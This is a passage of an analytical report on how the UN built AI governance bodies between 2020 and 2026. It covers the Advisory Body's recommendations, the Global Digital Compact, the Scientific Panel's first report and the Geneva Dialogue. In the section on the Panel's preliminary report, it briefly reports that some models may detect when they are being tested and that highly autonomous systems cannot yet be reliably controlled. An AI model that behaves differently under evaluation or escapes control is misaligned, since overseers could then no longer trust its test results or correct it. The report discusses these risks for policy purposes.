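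Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 68 were party to at least one, and 118 to none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one was in the Eastern European group, and none in the Western group.

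The figure of seven means little, because one of the texts was a G7 statement and only the G7's seven member countries could have been party to all of them. The figure of 118 is more informative, since endorsing a single text excluded a country from that count.

Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution disputed even that figure in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly* (2024), after reading a leaked draft. He pointed out that the G7 invited African leaders to its summits, and that the count left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which every UN member had taken part in adopting. He also thought it natural for the countries where AI was most advanced to move first. These are reasonable points, but an invitation to a summit is much less than a say over its text. The count supports what Guterres wrote in 2020 about developing countries and the leading AI forums, but it does not show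 that a UN institution would give those countries any influence over the companies that build AI.

### The seven recommendations

1. An independent scientific panel of unpaid experts would survey AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks every year, and issue shorter reports on particular subjects.
2. Governments, companies and civil society would hold a policy dialogue at the UN twice a year, where they could compare rules and share news of serious AI incidents.
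3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards, evaluate them and look for gaps.
4. A network of training centres would teach officials about AI governance and give researchers access to computing power and data.
5. A global fund would collect public and private contributions and spend them on computing, data and tools for countries that lacked them.
6. A global data framework would set common definitions and principles for the data that developers use to train AI.
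7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

Governments accepted the first two recommendations that same month, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts. Those recommendations separate the guidance and the forum that the Roadmap had combined in one body.

Kerry had warned against making the UN a "superstructure" over work that smaller groups were already doing well. He argued that a loose network of forums could adapt faster than 193 governments with very different interests, and that cooperation across borders did not require global governance. He supported UN work to spread access to AI, and would accept an AI office that helped others coordinate but did not make policy. The members described their office similarly, as "glue" between existing efforts. But they kept two proposals that he had criticised,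 the policy dialogue and the power of the standards exchange to evaluate other organisations' standards. None of the seven recommendations would let the UN bind a government or a company, so "superstructure" seems too strong.

### Why there was no AI agency

Guterres had publicly favoured an agency like the IAEA, and the terms of reference of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI invited its members to work out such an agency's functions, form and timetable. The members told governments in March 2024 that it was too early, and they did not recommend an agency in their final report. They explained that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers of inspection and enforcement, and that Member States had little desire for an expensive new organisation.

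The members also explained why the nuclear comparison was weak. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials, and governments control much of the supply. AI has a vast range of uses, and private companies have many of the strongest systems. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither.

The members described what might change their minds. Governments might need an agency if developers were close to building AI that nobody could control or contain, if people deployed systems that nobody could trace to an owner, or if AI showed signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the systems of 2024. They acknowledged that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear. They proposed that the scientific panel keep watch and that Member States make any decision. That would give governments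 some warning but perhaps not enough time, because treaties are slow to negotiate. The members gave the example of chemical weapons, on which governments agreed the first limits in 1899 and completed the present convention in 1993.

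## What the UN built next and which lessons it applied

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body released its final report. In the compact's AI provisions, which appear in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, governments committed to creating two of the seven institutions the Advisory Body recommended. On the other five, they agreed only to requests, encouragement or general promises of cooperation.

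| Advisory Body's recommendation | What governments agreed in the Compact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Establish it, on terms still to be negotiated | Taken up |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Start one beside existing UN meetings | Taken up on a smaller scale |
| Standards exchange | Call on standards organisations to work together | Weakened |
| Network of training centres | Encourage partnerships and use existing UN programmes | Weakened |
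| Global fund | Ask Guterres for voluntary financing options | Postponed |
| Framework for training data | Promote cooperation on good data sets | Dropped as a framework |
| AI office | Ask Guterres to propose an office for digital cooperation in general | Widened beyond AI |

Governments accepted a scientific panel and a new forum, which cost little. They were reluctant to approve anything that needed a large budget or would judge other organisations' work. US objections in early 2024 may explain part of this, but the US had also objected to the panel and the forum, and governments still accepted both.

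The UN began by turning the Envoy's Office into the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). The General Assembly made the decision on 24 December 2024, effective 1 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025). Gill, the former Technology Envoy, leads ODET. Its tasks, listed in CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, include advising UN leaders on technology and coordinating the UN's digital work, so it is not the dedicated AI office that the Advisory Body wanted. By July 2026 more than 20 countries, including China, had also nominated centres for the network of training centres, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

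### Eleven months of negotiation

The Compact left open who would sit on the Scientific Panel, who would choose them and how often the Global Dialogue would meet. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on these questions. According to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, consultations began on 17 January 2025, nearly four months after the Compact. Governments received a first draft on 19 March and reviewed it five times by 12 May. Four revisions followed, and the General Assembly adopted the final text on 26 August without a vote.

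Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the scientists. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to give the Scientific Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for what Oweke called a "vague" resolution, which did not explain how the Panel would set its rules of procedure.

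The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is clearer about membership and dates. The Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The panel must publish one report a year that assesses existing research without prescribing policy, and it may also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments excluded military AI from the work of both.

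Every government can attend the Dialogue, and only individuals sit on the Panel, so nobody has to decide which governments get a seat. The 2020 proposal would have required that decision.

### The vote on the Panel's members

Guterres chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and announced their names on 4 February 2026. The United States then asked for a recorded vote. It had let the resolution pass without one in August, although it forced a vote that same morning on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

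In February the American representative called the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly still appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine's delegate objected to the Russian expert's alleged links to a state-owned bank. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Two of the Panel's members are American.

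### Four months to a first report

The Scientific Panel first met on 3 March 2026. Its members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as Co-Chairs. They held more than 60 virtual meetings and a three-day in-person meeting, and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

In that report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI's capabilities were growing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI models, had risen from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and some models may detect when they are being tested. The panel also found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, a subject Guterres had left out of the Roadmap.

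The members described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose lead author is Bengio. Governments can make important decisions now with too little science behind them, or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. The members considered the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". They suggested ways to get evidence sooner, such as more realistic tests, methods for inspecting what happens inside a model, and monitoring of systems after release. They did not tell governments which risk to take, because the Assembly had asked them not to prescribe policy.

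At the launch, Guterres said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The report only partly supports this advice. The members counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument already in use and found little evidence of how well they work. A government that acts early may therefore choose a rule that does nothing. This is a stronger reason to measure the effects of early rules than to have no rules.

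### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July, five days after the report. The EU called it the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members in its statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an assessment by three legal scholars, puts attendance at more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Even on the lower country count, only about 30 Member States were missing, so most of the 118 countries that had joined none of the Advisory Body's seven sample initiatives must have attended.

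The Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw governments converging:

- AI can help development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Countries have very unequal computing power, data and skills, and need investment and cooperation.
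- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Almost any government could accept these points. The Scientific Panel's central warning, that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's capabilities, is not among them.

Agreement on human rights may also be weaker than the list suggests. The three scholars at EJIL: Talk! compared the statements that delegations made in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, but the developing countries' group, Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. A delegation can leave a subject out of a short speech without opposing it, so this is modest evidence of a split. The scholars were more hopeful about widening access to AI and the ability to govern it, where they thought the UN could get real commitments.

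In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), written for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Joris de Mooij argued that letting all countries take part on formally equal terms gives the UN a legitimacy that the G7 and the AI summits lack. But he added that it also makes it hard for governments to get beyond the "lowest common denominator". The four points from Geneva support both claims.

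### The timetables compared

The table counts complete months from each decision to the start of the body's work and to its first published output.

| Decision | Body appointed or first session held | Months | First output | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 proposal, June 2020 | Advisory Body, October 2023 | 40 | Interim report, December 2023 | 42 |
| Guterres's renewed plan, June 2023 | Advisory Body, October 2023 | 4 | Interim report, December 2023 | 6 |
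| Compact, September 2024 | Scientific Panel, February 2026 | 16 | Preliminary report, July 2026 | 21 |
| Compact, September 2024 | Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 21 | Co-Chairs' summary, September 2026 | 23 |
| Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Scientific Panel, February 2026 | 5 | Preliminary report, July 2026 | 10 |
| Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 10 | Co-Chairs' summary, September 2026 | 12 |

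Even counting from the Compact, the UN appointed the Scientific Panel in less than half the time it took to appoint the Advisory Body after the 2020 Roadmap. But the quickest route in the table is the one Guterres took in 2023, without a vote. The comparison also favors the Panel because the Advisory Body had already worked out much of the idea for it before governments agreed to it.

The three-year delay suggests four lessons for designing UN bodies. Governments may not have had the delay in mind when they negotiated the new bodies, so a design that matches a lesson does not prove that they applied it.

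### Is an Assembly mandate sturdier?

The new bodies have a mandate from the General Assembly, which the 2020 proposal lacked, so governments did apply this lesson.

The evidence so far is favourable. The American objection in February 2026 did not change the membership or the timetable. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, but the Panel's members serve until February 2029, and the resolution sets the location of the 2027 Dialogue. When the first Co-Chairs finished, the President of the General Assembly appointed new ones, as the resolution provides.

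Negotiating the mandate took 11 months, whereas in 2023 Guterres went from an announcement to a published report in six. Governments also put off some difficult decisions by leaving the Panel's procedures vague. The Assembly can decide at its 2027 review of the Compact whether the two bodies continue. Neither body has yet faced anything like the 18-month vacancy that preceded Gill's appointment.

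The proposed global fund shows that a request from the Assembly is not enough by itself. In the Compact, governments asked Guterres for financing options, and he delivered a report on them in 2025. In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion, according to UN News (2026), down from the $10 billion the Advisory Body had suggested in 2024. In July he was still promising to present recommendations soon, Eastleigh Voice reported. Governments had mandated only a report, and the fund had no opening date and no money. The AI body was in a similar position in 2021.

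### Do summit deadlines speed delivery?

In 2023, Guterres timed the Advisory Body's work for the Summit of the Future. Governments took the same approach in 2025, when they scheduled the first Dialogue alongside ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva and required the Scientific Panel to present its annual report there.

The Panel met this deadline with five days to spare, after less than four months of work. Oweke noted in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six to seven years to produce an assessment, and its counterpart on biodiversity takes about three. Those bodies put their drafts through extensive review. The AI Panel's members could work faster because they mostly summarised research that others had published, including the safety report led by Bengio.

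The deadline made the report less thorough. The members called it preliminary, left wider consultation with outside experts for later, and could not yet draw firm conclusions about AI's effects on jobs or the whole economy. The deadline also came after most of the delay. Governments had set no date in the Compact for the new bodies to start work, and they took almost a year to agree on one. The evidence therefore supports using deadlines to get a report from an existing group. There is weaker evidence that deadlines speed up the negotiations that create the group, and public concern about AI might have made everyone move faster even without a deadline.

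### Does science work better apart from negotiation?

The Roadmap had combined expert guidance with a political forum, and governments have now separated the two. The AI Panel does not need governments' approval for its text, unlike climate scientists, who need it for their summaries for policymakers. The Panel's members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source.

This probably helped the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI be blunt. Its members wrote that 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15 percent in China, and that such concentration could undermine democratic accountability. Delegations negotiating line by line might well have softened both points. But the Geneva summary suggests a drawback, since governments that had no part in writing a warning can easily leave it out of their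 conclusions. One report and one meeting are too few to show whether this will continue.

The separation is also incomplete. Governments appoint the members and chose to exclude military AI, so the Panel left autonomous weapons out of its report. Oweke doubted that the Panel could stay independent of large technology companies, because four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, which lets others judge the problem but does not remove it. After the vote in February, Britain's delegate urged the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreement, which would be an easy way to answer some of these doubts.

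Governments had wanted some distance from the UN Secretariat too. According to Oweke, they were unwilling to have ODET support the Panel and preferred a working group of many UN agencies. In practice, ODET coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with Gill at its head. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including ITU and UNESCO, and the drafting staff answered to the Panel on the report's content.

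### Can unstable funding halt a programme?

Governments acted least on this lesson. On 21 September 2024 UN staff told them that five paragraphs of the Compact would require resources. Guterres asked for $8.5 million to start carrying out the Pact for the Future, the wider agreement that includes the Compact. The Assembly approved $2.9 million and seven new posts, IISD reported. In 2025 the Assembly told him to support the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources" and encouraged donors to help.

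The UN then cut the Secretariat's existing resources by about 15 percent in money and almost 19 percent in posts, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. Guterres had, however, proposed more resources for ODET. The Panel's secretariat acknowledged that it could not have done its work without support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor.

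Both new bodies depend on voluntary money, much as the Envoy's Office did in 2021, yet both met their deadlines. This is further evidence that unstable funding alone did not stop the 2020 plan, and it suggests that continuity of staff matters more. Gill has led the UN's work on digital technology since July 2022, and borrowing rapporteurs from other agencies made the Panel less dependent on one small office. It is unknown what would happen if he left or if one of the four donors withdrew. Oweke also warned that UN agencies compete over mandates as donor money runs short.

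Money matters more for the help that developing countries were promised, because a fund for computing power needs billions, while donors can pay for a report with a few grants. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress to back up existing commitments.

### Preparing for 2027

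The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Scientific Panel has started publishing thematic briefs and is due to present its next annual report there.

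The new Co-Chairs have a harder task than the first pair, who only had to summarise what others said. They must hold consultations to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which will contribute to the Compact's review that September. The first Co-Chairs acknowledged that governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance.

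Any agreement will have limited influence over the companies that build AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that private firms produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025 and make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. Neither UN body can require anything of them. The Panel's members suggested a continuous UN platform, open to all countries, where the leading developers could talk with governments and scientists. This resembles the forum that Guterres described in 2020. Companies could join voluntarily, but the United States, home to many of the most important ones, voted against the Panel and considers the existing Dialogue an overreach. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Geneva meeting as part of a summer in which the two leading AI powers grew further apart. China voted for the Panel and wants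 it to concentrate on helping countries build capacity, which is also the subject governments in Geneva agreed on most easily.
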